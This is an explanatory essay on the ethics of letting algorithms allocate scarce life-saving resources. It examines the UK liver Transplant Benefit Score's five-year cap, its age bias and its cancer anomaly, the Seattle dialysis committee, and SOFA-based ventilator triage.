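# Delegating life-and-death decisions to AI systems

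## What it means to let a system choose who is harmed

Hospitals, insurers, carmakers and armed forces use software to help decide which people to treat, expose to danger or attack. Some of this software is a formula that a clerk could work out by hand, and some is a machine-learning model, a program whose makers fit it to past cases instead of writing its rules one by one. Usually a person still approves the result, and software that only recommends an action is called a decision-support system. But once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human action.

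Most of these programs are optimising systems, which pick whichever option scores best on a stated measure. *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) describes how users of this method reduce a real situation to a set of possible decisions, a goal and some constraints, such as a budget. A computer searches for the decision that does best on the goal within the constraints. The mathematics does not guarantee that the goal is a good one. For example, an advertiser can optimise for the attention people give its advertisements, and the result may still be bad for everyone else.

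### The parts of an allocating system

Separating a system that chooses who is harmed into an objective, a target variable, a prediction, a decision rule and a human check shows the choice people make at each.

The objective is the system's purpose, such as getting extra care to the patients who need it most. Organisations often don't write it down. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (2024) says this is partly because values are hard to articulate, and suggests interviewing the decision-makers, drafting a formula from their answers and revising it with them until it fits.

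The target variable is the quantity the system actually predicts or maximises, and it can differ greatly from the objective. ImpactPro, a product of the US company Optum, helps to choose patients for a high-risk care programme. Medical records don't measure need directly, so the software uses the cost of each patient's health care as a proxy, or measurable stand-in. But access to care is unequal, as Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) explain in *Against Predictive Optimization*. A very ill person who rarely gets to see a doctor costs little and so scores low. Often there is no single obvious target. *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (2023) gives the example of an employer who wants the "best" people and could predict several different things, each with its own effect on which groups get the jobs.

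The system predicts the target variable for each person, and someone must choose what data to use and how much error to tolerate. In 2017 Epic, a large US supplier of hospital software, released a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic claimed an accuracy between 0.76 and 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Wang and colleagues report that hundreds of hospitals adopted the tool. A 2021 study then found an accuracy of 0.63.

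A prediction has no effect until a decision rule turns it into an action, such as treating the ten patients with the highest scores or alerting a nurse when a score exceeds 0.8. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (2026) treats prediction and allocation separately, even for software that outputs the final allocation directly. One reason is that if the data make high-risk people easier to recognise in one group than in another, that group may receive almost all of a scarce resource. A rule also needs the right kind of prediction. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu et al., 2025) stresses that improving outcomes after a decision requires causal estimates. A doctor with one bed needs to know whom it would help, and that may not be the patient most likely to die.

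Someone then decides which people review the system's output, what information and how much time they get, and how freely they may disagree. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop* mentions one possible restriction, a limit on the number of decisions that depart from the algorithm's recommendation. Reviewers who have reached the limit can no longer overrule the algorithm.

### Rescue, risk and harm

The same five parts can serve very different acts. A transplant service allocates rescue, because more people need a liver than can get one, and those who go without die of their disease. A self-driving car distributes risk, because its speed and the space it leaves beside a cyclist raise one person's chance of injury and lower another's. A weapon inflicts harm on people its user could have left alone.

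Many ethicists think inflicting harm is harder to justify than failing to prevent it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* traces much of the modern debate to cases like Philippa Foot's judge, who can prevent a riot that would kill five people only by framing and killing an innocent man. Foot thought this would be wrong, even though four fewer people would die. Warren Quinn explained such verdicts by arguing that a person's right not to be harmed is stronger than their right to be helped, so it takes much weightier considerations to override it. Frances Kamm tests the distinction with a runaway trolley heading for five people, which a bystander could turn onto another track where five others stand. If doing and allowing harm were morally equivalent, the bystander could either turn the trolley or leave it alone, but it seems clear that she must leave it alone.

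James Rachels argued that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. In his example, Smith drowns a child in the bath. Jones goes in to do the same, finds the child already unconscious under the water, and leaves him there. The two men seem equally wicked. Quinn's answer is that killing takes more to justify than letting die, but the two can be equally bad when neither is justified. Justification seems the right focus for software, because its designers have to justify a rule in advance. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, are not persuaded by Quinn's answer.

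Killing and letting die are not always easy to tell apart. Making a death only probable does not turn killing into letting die. A poisoner whose doses have a 20% chance of failing still kills when they work, so a system that distributes risk may also be doing harm. Withdrawing help is harder to classify. Philosophers dispute whether someone who cancels a payment that feeds a starving child harms the child or merely lets it die, and moving a ventilator from one patient to another raises the same question.

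A hospital with too few machines has to deny one to some patients who need it, but an army choosing targets can always choose nobody. A ranked list of potential targets still puts someone first, even if no one on it is a legitimate target.

### One ventilator, three patients

Triage means deciding who gets treatment, or who gets it first, when not everyone can be treated at once. Suppose a hospital has one free ventilator and three patients who need it now.

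| Patient | Survival without it | Survival with it | Gain in survival | Years of life if they survive | Expected life-years gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 50% | 40 points | 50 | 20 |
| B | 20% | 90% | 70 points | 10 | 7 |
| C | 5% | 20% | 15 points | 30 | 4.5 |

A doctor who wants to save the most lives gives the ventilator to B, whose chance of survival rises most. A doctor who wants to save the most life-years (expected extra years of life, summed over people) multiplies each patient's gain in chance by the years they would live if they survived, and gives it to A (0.4 × 50 = 20). A doctor who treats the sickest first gives it to C, who has the poorest chance without it. All three accept the same medical facts, so they would still disagree even if a perfect predictor supplied every figure in the table.

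Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009), in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, make the general point that no purely medical criterion is free of values. They sort eight principles into four groups:

- **Treating people equally:** a lottery, or first come, first served.
- **Favouring the worst-off:** the sickest first, or the youngest first.
- **Maximising total benefit:** the most lives, or the most life-years.
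- **Promoting and rewarding usefulness:** priority for people who can help save others, such as vaccine workers, or for people who have already made a sacrifice, such as past organ donors.

Persad and colleagues think none of the eight principles is enough alone, and that some have more serious flaws. First come, first served favours people with money, information and fast transport. Sickest first ignores how much a patient stands to gain, and it considers only how ill people are now, though a healthier patient with a progressive disease may end up worse off. Their own proposal, the complete lives system, prioritises younger people who have not yet lived a full life, and also considers prognosis, lives saved, lotteries and, in some emergencies, usefulness to others. It would probably favour A if A has fifty years left because A is young. But combining principles requires weighting them, and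 Persad and colleagues concede that people disagree about the weights too.

Another response is to hold a lottery instead of always giving the ventilator to the top scorer. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) discusses the philosopher John Broome's idea that people have claims to a scarce good, and that a lottery weighted by the strength of those claims gives even the weaker ones some satisfaction. If the gain in survival measured the strength of a claim, A would have a 32% chance of the ventilator, B 56% and C 12%. This lottery would save 0.54 lives per use on average, compared with 0.70 for always choosing the patient in B's position, so it would lead to about one extra death in every six uses.

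### Whether the numbers should count

Even the aim of saving the most lives needs a defence. In "Should the Numbers Count?" (1977), the philosopher John Taurek imagined a drug that could save either David, who needs all of it, or five other people, who need a fifth each. Taurek would flip a coin to give each of the six an equal chance. Lawlor's *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* (2006) finds this view less strange once it is understood as motivated by equal respect. It is still fairly strange, because the same reasoning would have us flip a coin between David and five million people.

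Taurek had two main reasons. First, each of the five stands to lose only their own life, so none of them faces a larger loss than David does. Second, David could permissibly save himself if the choice were his, so Taurek thought a stranger could permissibly save him too.

Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, rejects both of Taurek's arguments. David may favour himself because the life at stake is his own, and a stranger has no such excuse. Parfit also argues that fifty headaches involve more suffering than one, whether one person has them all or fifty people have one each. The strongest part of his reply appeals to a value Taurek himself holds: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more."

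That last step needs further support, because a coin toss also treats people equally. Kamm and T. M. Scanlon argue that the claims balance when there is one person on each side. If a second person joins one side and the decision procedure stays the same, her presence has made no difference, which is hard to reconcile with counting her at all. A follower of Taurek can answer that she did get an equal chance. Most ethicists side with Parfit, with good reason, but the argument depends on the premise that an additional person should break the tie.

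A hospital deciding who gets one ventilator on one night has no groups of patients to count. Counting becomes relevant when the hospital adopts a rule for a thousand nights, because it can then compare how many patients each possible rule would save, and an optimising system maximises that kind of total.

### Arbitrary numbers

People who agree on all of this still have to put numbers into the rule. Some of those numbers are arbitrary, in that the reasons for the decision do not favor the chosen value over a nearby one.

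One example is a time horizon, where the hospital maximises life-years but counts only those within a set period. Britain's liver transplant score uses five years. Over that period, A gains 0.4 × 5 = 2 years and B gains 0.7 × 5 = 3.5, so B gets the ventilator. A overtakes B only when the horizon passes 17.5 years, so changing the horizon can change who gets the ventilator even if both patients' conditions stay the same.

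Cut-offs and quotas can select different people. A cut-off selects everyone at or above a certain score, while a quota selects a fixed number of people whatever their scores. Suppose four people have scores of 0.95, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. A cut-off of 0.8 selects the first two, and a quota of three also selects the person at 0.6. If the scores are accurate probabilities that each person is, say, an enemy fighter, the cut-off produces 0.15 mistaken selections on average (0.05 + 0.10) and the quota produces 0.55. A limit on permitted harm, such as the number of bystanders an attacker may kill, is also hard to set precisely. One can argue that fewer deaths are better and that some number is too many, but it is hard to argue that eleven deaths are acceptable and twelve are not.

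Sometimes a quota comes from a physical limit, as when a hospital has only three ventilators. Capacity then tends to outweigh every other consideration. In tests reported in *Operationalizing Fairness* (2026), capacity alone set the cut-off in at least 70% of configurations, so the designers' ethical weights had little effect. Ignoring capacity is also wasteful. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) compared cut-offs for sepsis alerts and found that fixed ones left nurses' time unused when capacity was high. When nurses were scarce, a fixed cut-off would have needed roughly 67% more nurse capacity to perform as well as the best one. No comparable fact determines how many people an army should attack. A quota for attacks reflects how much output someone wants, and filling it can mean selecting people further down the list.

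Some line must exist. A state needs a voting age, even though no argument singles out eighteen over seventeen and a half, and a public line prevents a good deal of haggling and favouritism. These reasons justify having a line, but they give less support to a particular line that nobody tested. Wang and colleagues describe a US tool for decisions on pre-trial detention whose risk thresholds came from national data. Some places that used it had rates of violent reoffending less than a tenth of those in the national data, and there the thresholds led to too much detention. Needing a line also doesn't mean that people just either side of it must be treated in opposite ways. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025), which studies the choice of a fixed number of people from a larger pool, mentions that a person or a weighted lottery could decide the most uncertain cases instead.

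### The case for delegation

Anyone who objects to software making these choices has to consider how people make them without it. The best-known example is a committee in Seattle, which Shana Alexander (1962) described in *Life* magazine. A new tube had made it possible to connect patients to an artificial kidney repeatedly, but treatment cost $15,000 a year per patient and the city had places for very few. From the summer of 1961, a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labour leader and a surgeon met, unpaid and anonymous, to choose who would get them.

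Doctors screened out unsuitable patients and advised the committee to refuse children and anyone over 45. The members then limited the places to residents of Washington State, whose taxes had helped pay for the research. "This was arbitrary too," one of them admitted, "but we had to start somewhere!" The rule eliminated their first candidate, a doctor's wife from a neighbouring state.

Alexander pieced together one meeting from the members' memories. The committee took an hour and a half to choose two of five candidates. The housewife favoured a chemist and an accountant for their education. The surgeon was impressed by a businessman's church work. The labour leader considered how likely each candidate's widow was to remarry, and said elsewhere that a man's job, education and wealth meant nothing to him. They settled on the businessman and an aircraft worker with six children. They relied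 on information from the patients' own doctors, some of whom wrote better than others. Critics called the use of "social worth" discriminatory and, as Ross (2012) recounts in *God Panels and the History of Hemodialysis in America*, derided the committee as a "God panel". Centres outside Seattle limited treatment on similar grounds, according to the National Academies' *Kidney Failure and the Federal Government* (1991).

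A formula has real advantages over the committee. It gives the same answer to the same facts, whoever applies it, and it takes seconds rather than an evening. If the formula is published, anyone can rerun it, see who loses by it and argue for a different one. Between 2004 and 2014, patients, surgeons, data scientists, officials and advocates worked out new US rules for offering donated kidneys. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, presents the process as a rare example of building such an algorithm accountably. David Robinson, who wrote a history of the process, also warned at a Stanford HAI seminar that people often cannot understand or influence the systems that make decisions about them. If a formula is secret, the public cannot check or challenge it in this way. Consistency also has a drawback, because a bad rule repeats its mistake wherever it is used.

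Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that even when the software is right, someone denied life-saving treatment by an insurer deserves a decision from a person who appreciates what is at stake for her and takes responsibility for making it. Susienka concludes that there should be a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases. This worry is separate from the responsibility gap, which arises when someone should answer for a harm but nobody meets the usual conditions for blame.

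The Seattle committee's experience gives Susienka's argument mixed support. The surgeon spoke of deep regret and dreadful doubt on hearing that a rejected patient had died. But an anonymous committee can itself relieve people of the moral weight of choosing. The members knew the candidates only by number, the surgeon slept better after a committee case than after one of his own, and the banker thought the committee's function was to take the pressure off the doctors.

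The committee took the number of places as fixed, as any ranking does. But the banker remarked that with money from Congress they could treat everyone, and in 1972 Congress did fund dialysis for nearly all Americans who needed it. About 10,000 patients were then receiving it, at a cost of $280 million a year. By 2008 there were 382,000 patients, and the cost was $39.5 billion. Ross considers the programme unsustainable and argues for openly rationing dialysis again, with quality-adjusted years of life as one of the guides.

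## The British liver transplant score

Until 2018, most donated livers in the UK went to the transplant centre for the zone where the donor had died. Doctors there chose among their own patients, mainly by how ill they were. They measured this with the UK End-stage Liver Disease score (UKELD), a formula based on a few blood tests. On 20 March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that manages organ donation, replaced much of this system with the National Liver Offering Scheme, in which a computer ranks patients from the whole country for each liver.

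The plan dates from November 2013. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the policy in force from October 2025, a working group had to find the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined the list. A year later the group recommended ranking patients by transplant benefit, which is how much longer a patient would live with a particular liver than with no transplant. On the scheme's public web page, *National Liver Offering Scheme*, NHS Blood and Transplant promises more life-years from transplanted livers and fewer deaths on the list. These aims can conflict. If a patient would die next month without a liver and in six years with it, giving them the liver prevents a death on the list but may gain fewer life-years than giving it to someone else.

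### Who gets the first offer

The ranking comes late in the process. After a donor's brain-stem death, NHS Blood and Transplant offers the liver to these groups in turn:

1. Super-urgent patients, such as people whose liver has failed suddenly. Whoever registered first comes first.
2. Children with hepatoblastoma, a rare liver cancer, and a few other patients with special priority.
3. Patients who need an intestine, a heart or lungs as well as a liver.
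4. Children and very small adults, if the liver is suitable for splitting and they can take part of it.
5. Everyone else on the adult waiting list, along with some larger children.

At the fifth step, the computer randomly chooses between two lists. It has a 90% chance of choosing the list of patients with chronic liver disease or liver cancer, who are ranked by the Transplant Benefit Score. Otherwise it chooses the list for "variant syndromes", conditions such as unbearable itching whose burden UKELD does not capture well. Patients on that list are ranked by waiting time. The 90:10 split is based on the two groups' shares of new registrations.

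The computer ranks patients who have a suitable blood group and weigh within 20 kilograms of the donor. It calculates each score to five decimal places and settles any tie by registration number. The top patient's transplant centre then has 45 minutes to answer. Its surgeons may refuse the liver but may not accept it for another of their patients. Once centres have refused a liver for seven named patients because of its condition, every centre gets the offer at the same time.

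The score decides only a minority of transplants. Livers from donors whose heart has stopped (donors after circulatory death) still go to the local centre, which picks the patient. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, reports 6,623 transplants in the scheme's first seven and a half years. Only 2,389 livers, equal to about 36% of that total, went to a named patient on the score-ranked list. That count excludes fifteen weeks in 2020 when, because of the pandemic, the service let centres choose any urgent patient.

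### From blood tests to a score

For each patient on the ranked list, the computer estimates two quantities. A methods paper from November 2021, NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, labels them M1 and M2. M1 is the patient's expected survival over the next five years without a transplant. M2 is their expected survival over the five years after a transplant with the liver on offer. The Transplant Benefit Score is the difference between them:

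**TBS = M2 − M1**

Both estimates come from survival curves, which give the chance that a patient is still alive at each point in time. The area under the curve up to year five is the expected time alive within those five years, so it cannot exceed five years. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues put M2 at about 4.5 years for most groups of patients, since about 85% of these patients live at least five years after a transplant.

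The curves come from Cox regression, a standard method in medical statistics. It starts with a baseline curve and multiplies the risk of dying by a factor for each of the patient's characteristics. In the original waiting-list model for patients without cancer, doubling creatinine, a blood marker of poor kidney function, multiplied the risk by about 1.75. The current policy lists sixteen characteristics of the patient and six of the donor. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Compliance with Sequential Data Collection Submission* explains that transplant centres have to send in fresh test results regularly because the computer ranks people on the latest ones.

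The score uses Cox regression, not modern machine learning. A reader commenting on the essay by Narayanan and colleagues complained that calling Cox regression "AI" was itself snake oil. The essay uses the term because the formula comes from data-driven optimisation and is too complex for a doctor or patient to work out in their head. The label matters little here because the problems below would arise with either kind of model.

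The statisticians first fitted the waiting-list model to people who joined the list between 2006 and 2012. Many of them left the list because they got a liver, and the sickest tended to get one soonest. The patients who remained were healthier, so a simple curve would have made waiting look safer than it was. To correct for this, the statisticians gave extra weight to remaining patients who resembled those who had left. The method is recognised, but it made the estimates less precise.

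A more basic weakness is that the post-transplant model doesn't predict very well. NHS Blood and Transplant reports its accuracy as a concordance, roughly the chance that the model correctly picks which of two patients will live longer. Random guessing would score 0.5. For patients without cancer, the original model scored 0.62 and the slimmed-down update scored 0.60.

If M2 is about 4.5 for nearly everyone, it barely affects the ranking. The score is then roughly 4.5 − M1, so patients with the least time left without a transplant rank highest. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the scheme mostly measures need. This is awkward because modelling survival after the transplant was supposed to be its main advantage over UKELD.

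### Five years instead of a lifetime

One objective of the scheme is to gain life-years, but its target variable includes only those gained within five years. A young patient gains most of the life-years from a new liver after that.

Suppose a 30-year-old and a 62-year-old are both waiting for the same liver. The figures below are invented. Each cell gives the number of years a patient can expect to live, first without a transplant and then with one.

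| Period counted | 30-year-old | Gain | 62-year-old | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next 5 years | 4.0, then 4.5 | 0.5 | 1.5, then 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Next 10 years | 6.5, then 8.6 | 2.1 | 1.8, then 8.3 | 6.5 |
| Whole life | 11, then 35 | 24 | 2, then 15 | 13 |

The 62-year-old scores six times as high as the 30-year-old on the five-year count and gets the liver, although the 30-year-old would gain almost twice as much over a whole life. Better five-year predictions wouldn't change the order, because in this example they are already correct. Extending the count to ten years wouldn't change it either, since the 62-year-old would still gain about three times as much as the younger patient.

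Narayanan and colleagues quote the designers' explanation that they chose five years because five years of follow-up "were readily available" and longer follow-up was not. Even the five-year data were limited. Few people are still waiting after two years on the list, so there was little evidence of how long they would survive in years three to five. For the 2022 update, the working group drew on other registries and known data to estimate a clinically plausible curve to use instead. Extrapolating thirty years takes more guesswork than extrapolating three, but leaving the later years out of the score values them at zero.

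In 2015, three years before the score's launch, a patient group objected through official channels that the cap would underestimate what younger patients gain, and that the model ignored how many more years a young person loses by dying. It also argued that long waits especially harm young people's careers and family lives. It noted that children and small adults would keep their own priority for some livers, while young adults would have to compete with everyone else.

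The cap was part of the score at launch and remained after the 2022 revision. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that the developers didn't realise how severe its effect was. Even when the developers discussed the cap as a limitation in a 2024 paper, they didn't mention that it pushes younger patients down the list. The essay also suggests that people focused on the characteristics that go into the score, which public information about the scheme emphasises, when the choice of what to predict often matters more for fairness.

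Attia and colleagues tested the effect of age in a 2024 modelling study in *The Lancet Healthy Longevity*. They found that the formula predicts a larger benefit for older patients than for many younger patients with a UKELD above 60, which the study classes as high-urgency disease. This was true even for some older patients who were not ill enough to meet the minimum criteria for joining the list. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint response from seven patient organisations, quotes this as the main result. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the *Financial Times* that people under 45 could not score high enough for priority however ill they were.

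Putting the 62-year-old first is defensible because the 30-year-old can probably wait for another liver. My table leaves out this possibility, since it compares a transplant now with no transplant at all. If a second liver arrives in a year, giving the first to the older patient may save both, whereas in the opposite order the older one may well die. This should matter in a scheme meant to keep deaths on the list low. But the defence only works if the younger patient eventually gets a liver. If new, older patients keep joining the list above younger ones, as Trivedi's remark suggests, a score that treats the younger ones as able to wait will pass them over until they are too ill or dead. Some do get a liver by other routes, including from those that centres allocate themselves.

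### The cancer anomaly

All else being equal, the original model predicted that a patient with liver cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than a patient without it. Attia and colleagues reported this in *The Lancet* in 2023, and also found that the model rarely allocated livers to patients with cancer in the first three years, excluding the pandemic suspension.

The scheme uses separate models for the two groups, which made the mistake hard to see. Each model looks sensible alone, and the oddity appears only when someone runs the same patient's data through both. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the cancer patients in the data may have been younger or healthier in other ways.

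The methods paper points to another likely cause. Each model adjusts for the year a patient joined the list, so the designers had to pick one of the old years to use for new patients. They picked the earliest, which was 2006 for patients without cancer and 2009 for patients with it. In the model for patients without cancer, 2006 was the deadliest of the seven years, with a risk of dying about 50% higher than in 2012. In the cancer model, 2009 was one of the safer years. The risk for patients who joined in 2011 was about 2.6 times as high, although this figure is very uncertain because the data included only 660 cancer registrations. The choice of year therefore made new patients without cancer look closer to death and new cancer patients look safer. The choice was arbitrary, because nothing about a person who joined the list in 2019 makes 2006 or 2009 the right year to compare them with.

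The same reader of the essay by Narayanan and colleagues summarises two letters in *The Lancet* that replied to the score's critics. In the first, Raj and colleagues argued that young people with cancer have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer comes back, and that the score had reduced deaths on the waiting list. In the second, Qu and Schmelzle pointed out that MELD, the severity score the critics preferred, has its own problems with cancer patients. I find the first letter only partly convincing. It could justify a lower priority for many cancer patients as a group, but it doesn't explain why adding a tumour to an otherwise identical patient should lengthen their predicted life.

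The scheme's own monitors had noticed that cancer patients were getting few offers, and in November 2019 the Liver Advisory Group, the committee of specialists that oversees the rules, agreed to investigate. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a progress report from May 2020, records that updated estimates gave scores that matched clinical opinion for cancer patients but not for other patients. Further work included fourteen simulations that replayed the year from April 2018 with different versions of the models. The new estimates went live on 4 October 2022. They used data from more patients, placed new registrations in the most recent group of years, and kept only statistically significant factors.

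Seven months later, in May 2023, the service had to revise that correction, setting the effect of being in hospital to zero for patients without cancer. NHS Blood and Transplant says the change resulted from a discussion among the scheme's monitors and advisers, and the 2021 methods paper suggests why it was needed. Patients in hospital had about 45% less risk of dying than outpatients in the updated waiting-list model, and about 20% more in the post-transplant model. Both effects lower the score, so a patient ill enough to be in hospital would have dropped down the ranking.

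A statistically significant pattern can still lead to this kind of result. Narayanan and colleagues describe a well-known model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. The pattern was real, but it existed because hospitals sent those patients to intensive care. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed intensive care, it would have denied these patients the treatment that lowered their risk.

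A software error also affected the liver scheme. On 11 September 2019, an untested change to the scheme went live alongside the service's new rules for kidneys and pancreases. The change altered how many patients appeared on the list of named offers, and the service removed it eight days later. The same error could have affected a perfectly designed score just as easily, and a discussion of objectives and target variables can easily overlook this kind of failure.

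### Whether fewer people died

The case for the score rests largely on deaths on the waiting list, and the evidence for a fall in those deaths is mixed.

Simulations can compare rules that nobody has tried on real patients. In the service's exercise, 1,194 registrations competed for 559 livers under each version of the models. But some patients who got a liver in reality do not get one in the simulation, and nobody knows when they would have died without it. The statisticians took the date from M1, so they judged the models partly by deaths that the same kind of model had predicted. The study of age by Attia and colleagues shows how the formula orders patients, but it can't show how many young people died as a result.

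Allen and colleagues compared real patients before and after the launch, in a *Journal of Hepatology* paper that NHS Blood and Transplant dates to June 2024. In the scheme's first two years, mortality on the waiting list was significantly lower than before (p < 0.0001), survival from the date of listing was significantly better (p = 0.005), and survival after transplant did not get worse.

But when the score was introduced in 2018, the UK also began sharing livers across the whole country. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that this alone may have helped very ill patients in regions that previously had too few livers. Survival on the waiting list was also already improving. NHS Blood and Transplant found that it had risen for most liver diseases among people who registered between 2010 and 2016, before the scheme existed. Comparing results before and after 2018 can therefore overstate the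 score's benefit.

The raw figures over a longer period are less encouraging. NHS Blood and Transplant reports the share of adult patients who, within a year of joining the list, died waiting or came off it because they had become too ill. This share was 10% to 11% before the scheme began and 6% to 12% afterwards, depending on the year. Within two years of joining, it was 12% to 14% before and 9% to 14% after. Survival one year after a transplant did not change significantly.

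These figures include the pandemic and aren't adjusted for changes in the supply of livers or in how ill people were when they joined the waiting list. An early benefit may have faded, or the results may have varied from year to year around a similar average. The figures are consistent with Allen and colleagues' result for the first two years, but they don't show a lasting fall in deaths.

In the same monitoring report, the age mix of patients who received livers from brain-dead donors changed significantly across the periods, although the median age of new adult patients stayed between 54 and 56. The significance test doesn't show which age groups received a larger share. None of this evidence measures life-years gained over a whole lifetime, so it is still unknown whether the scheme achieves that part of its purpose.

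### Sarah Meredith and the missing appeal

In November 2023 the *Financial Times* reported on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient with several genetic conditions, including cystic fibrosis. According to Narayanan and colleagues, she learned by accident that a score would decide whether she got a liver. Her liver doctors lacked basic knowledge of it. No doctor could override the score, and there was no appeals process. When she asked the health service for an explanation, it repeatedly told her that she wouldn't understand.

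She found out how the score behaved anyway, through a web calculator made by Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist, and his team. Anyone can use it without understanding Cox regression, for example by changing only the age to see what happens to the score. Patients usually want to know why they rank where they do and what would move them up, and a calculator can show them much of that, even though the formula's inner workings may be hard to explain.

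This isn't really a responsibility gap, because NHS Blood and Transplant runs the scheme and the Liver Advisory Group can change it. Narayanan and colleagues accept that the developers were trying to save lives, put a lot of thought into the system and consulted the public. The difficulty was that Meredith could not get any of these people to reconsider her case. Her surgeons could turn down a liver on her behalf but could not claim one for her.

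If every surgeon could move a patient up the list, the national ranking would soon mean very little, and patients with persistent doctors would do best. An appeal to doctors from other centres would avoid most of these problems. Britain already has such a panel for patients who do not meet the usual criteria for joining the waiting list, and it aims to decide non-urgent cases within five working days. It is hard to see why patients already on the list should have had no similar appeal. An appeal would be too slow once a liver is available, but it could correct a patient's priority before then.

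An appeals panel would still need to know what counts as a good reason. Trivedi said that patients found the age bias particularly unfair because younger people often have liver disease from birth or childhood, while older patients more often develop it through drinking or other habits. Narayanan and colleagues observe that no committee would want to decide how large a penalty drinkers deserve, so a formula tends to leave such questions out. They don't object to maximising benefit, but they want the public to choose that aim democratically rather than have it adopted because it is easy to calculate. I think leaving blame out may be right, because the Seattle dialysis committee could weigh people's characters and its record gives little support for doing so.

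### What the 2025 review recommended

A formal review of the scheme took up many of these complaints. In April 2025 the seven patient organisations accepted that fewer people were dying on the waiting list, but asked for independent scrutiny of the calculation, a reassessment of the weight given to age, and some recognition of quality of life. One patient described waiting more than three years and being too ill by the second year to work or do much beyond napping on the sofa. The score counts such a year as a full year of survival, so a patient who is likely to survive several years in that state has a high M1 and therefore a low score.

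PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response from September 2025 to a draft of the review, sets out the main recommendations. The charity represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease of the bile ducts that doctors often diagnose in patients' twenties or thirties. According to its account, the review recommended:

- **Need:** a score based on need, which would include quality of life and clinical factors beyond UKELD.
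- **Age:** no use of age as an unadjusted variable.
- **Calculator:** a tool with which patients and others can work out a priority score.
- **Appeals:** a process for challenging a patient's priority.

The draft also proposed bringing cancer and variant syndromes into a single system, with standard extra points for certain diagnoses. It conceded that there are few validated ways to measure quality of life for this purpose, and found that some changes the service's own advisers had already agreed had not yet been implemented. PSC Support says this delay had lasted more than five years. It wants local centres to keep control of livers donated after circulatory death until a new system is shown to work, because doctors have used those livers to help patients whom the score disadvantages.

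The recommendation on age would remove a disadvantage for younger patients, but the scheme still wouldn't maximise lifetime benefit. If the score ignored age completely, a 30-year-old and a 62-year-old with the same disease and test results would have equal priority. A score that counted all the years each patient could gain would often put the 30-year-old first. Narayanan and colleagues had considered dropping age, but preferred either collecting better long-term data or constraining the formula so that the age mix of recipients matches what society thinks fair. They admitted that dropping age might be easier to defend to non-experts.

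Ranking by need also gives up part of the original plan to send each liver where it would do the most good. The change may be smaller than it sounds, because the existing score already measures mostly need. An openly need-based score would at least be simpler to explain. But it could give livers to patients too ill to gain much from them, which was the usual objection to putting the sickest first. The new design will therefore still need some limit based on the expected result of the transplant.

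Implementation had barely begun by the start of 2026. In the December and January issue of *Medical Director Bulletin*, Manas (2025) announced that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the next phase. Rowe co-wrote both papers by Attia and colleagues, so one of the score's published critics now shares responsibility for replacing it. NHS Blood and Transplant's statisticians were still helping to evaluate which changes the scheme needed. Manas gave no date for a new score, and the policy that took effect on 3 October 2025 still ranks patients by the Transplant Benefit Score.

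## Emergency triage: ventilator scores and DARPA's triage programme

A patient waiting for a liver usually has weeks or months, but one who can't breathe may have hours. By March 2020 Italian hospitals had run short of ventilators for COVID-19 patients, and American hospitals feared they would be next. Many American hospitals adopted a model policy by Douglas White, an intensive care specialist at the University of Pittsburgh, and Bernard Lo of the Greenwall Foundation, which funds bioethics research. The policy scores patients from 1 to 8 using their test results and medical history. A doctor could work out the score on paper, but the policy is still an allocation algorithm, and someone had to choose its target variable and cut-offs.

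### Points for a ventilator

The main component of ventilator scores is the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, or SOFA. According to *SOFA score performs worse than age for predicting mortality*, a European working group developed it in 1994 to describe organ failure in patients with sepsis. Doctors grade six organ systems from 0 to 4, using the worst results of the past 24 hours, and add up the grades. Later studies used the total to predict death. A survey of 26 COVID-19 ventilator policies found that 20 relied on SOFA.

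*Allocation of Scarce Critical Care Resources During a Public Health Emergency* (White and Lo, 2020) converts the SOFA total into one to four points and adds more for other serious illnesses. Patients with the fewest points get priority.

| Points | SOFA total | Other illness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 6 | None at this level |
| 2 | 6 to 8 | Major condition that shortens long-term survival |
| 3 | 9 to 11 | None at this level |
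| 4 | 12 or more | Condition likely to cause death within a year |

The SOFA column is meant to save the most lives, and the other column the most life-years. At least twice a day, hospital leaders decide which scores qualify for intensive care, based on how many machines are available and how many patients they expect. A hospital can also sort patients into colour groups, with red (1 to 3 points) going first, then orange (4 or 5), then yellow (6 to 8).

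Suppose two patients both have moderately severe chronic lung disease, which adds two points. One has a SOFA total of 5, so she has three points and is in the red group. The other has a SOFA total of 6, so he has four points and is in the orange group. The difference could be one grade on a single blood test. If there are only enough ventilators for the red group, she gets one and he doesn't. A third patient with a SOFA total of 11 and no other illness would also have three points and be in the red group.

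Permanent kidney failure adds two points for patients under 75 and four for those over 75. It can also count twice, because SOFA already scores kidney function.

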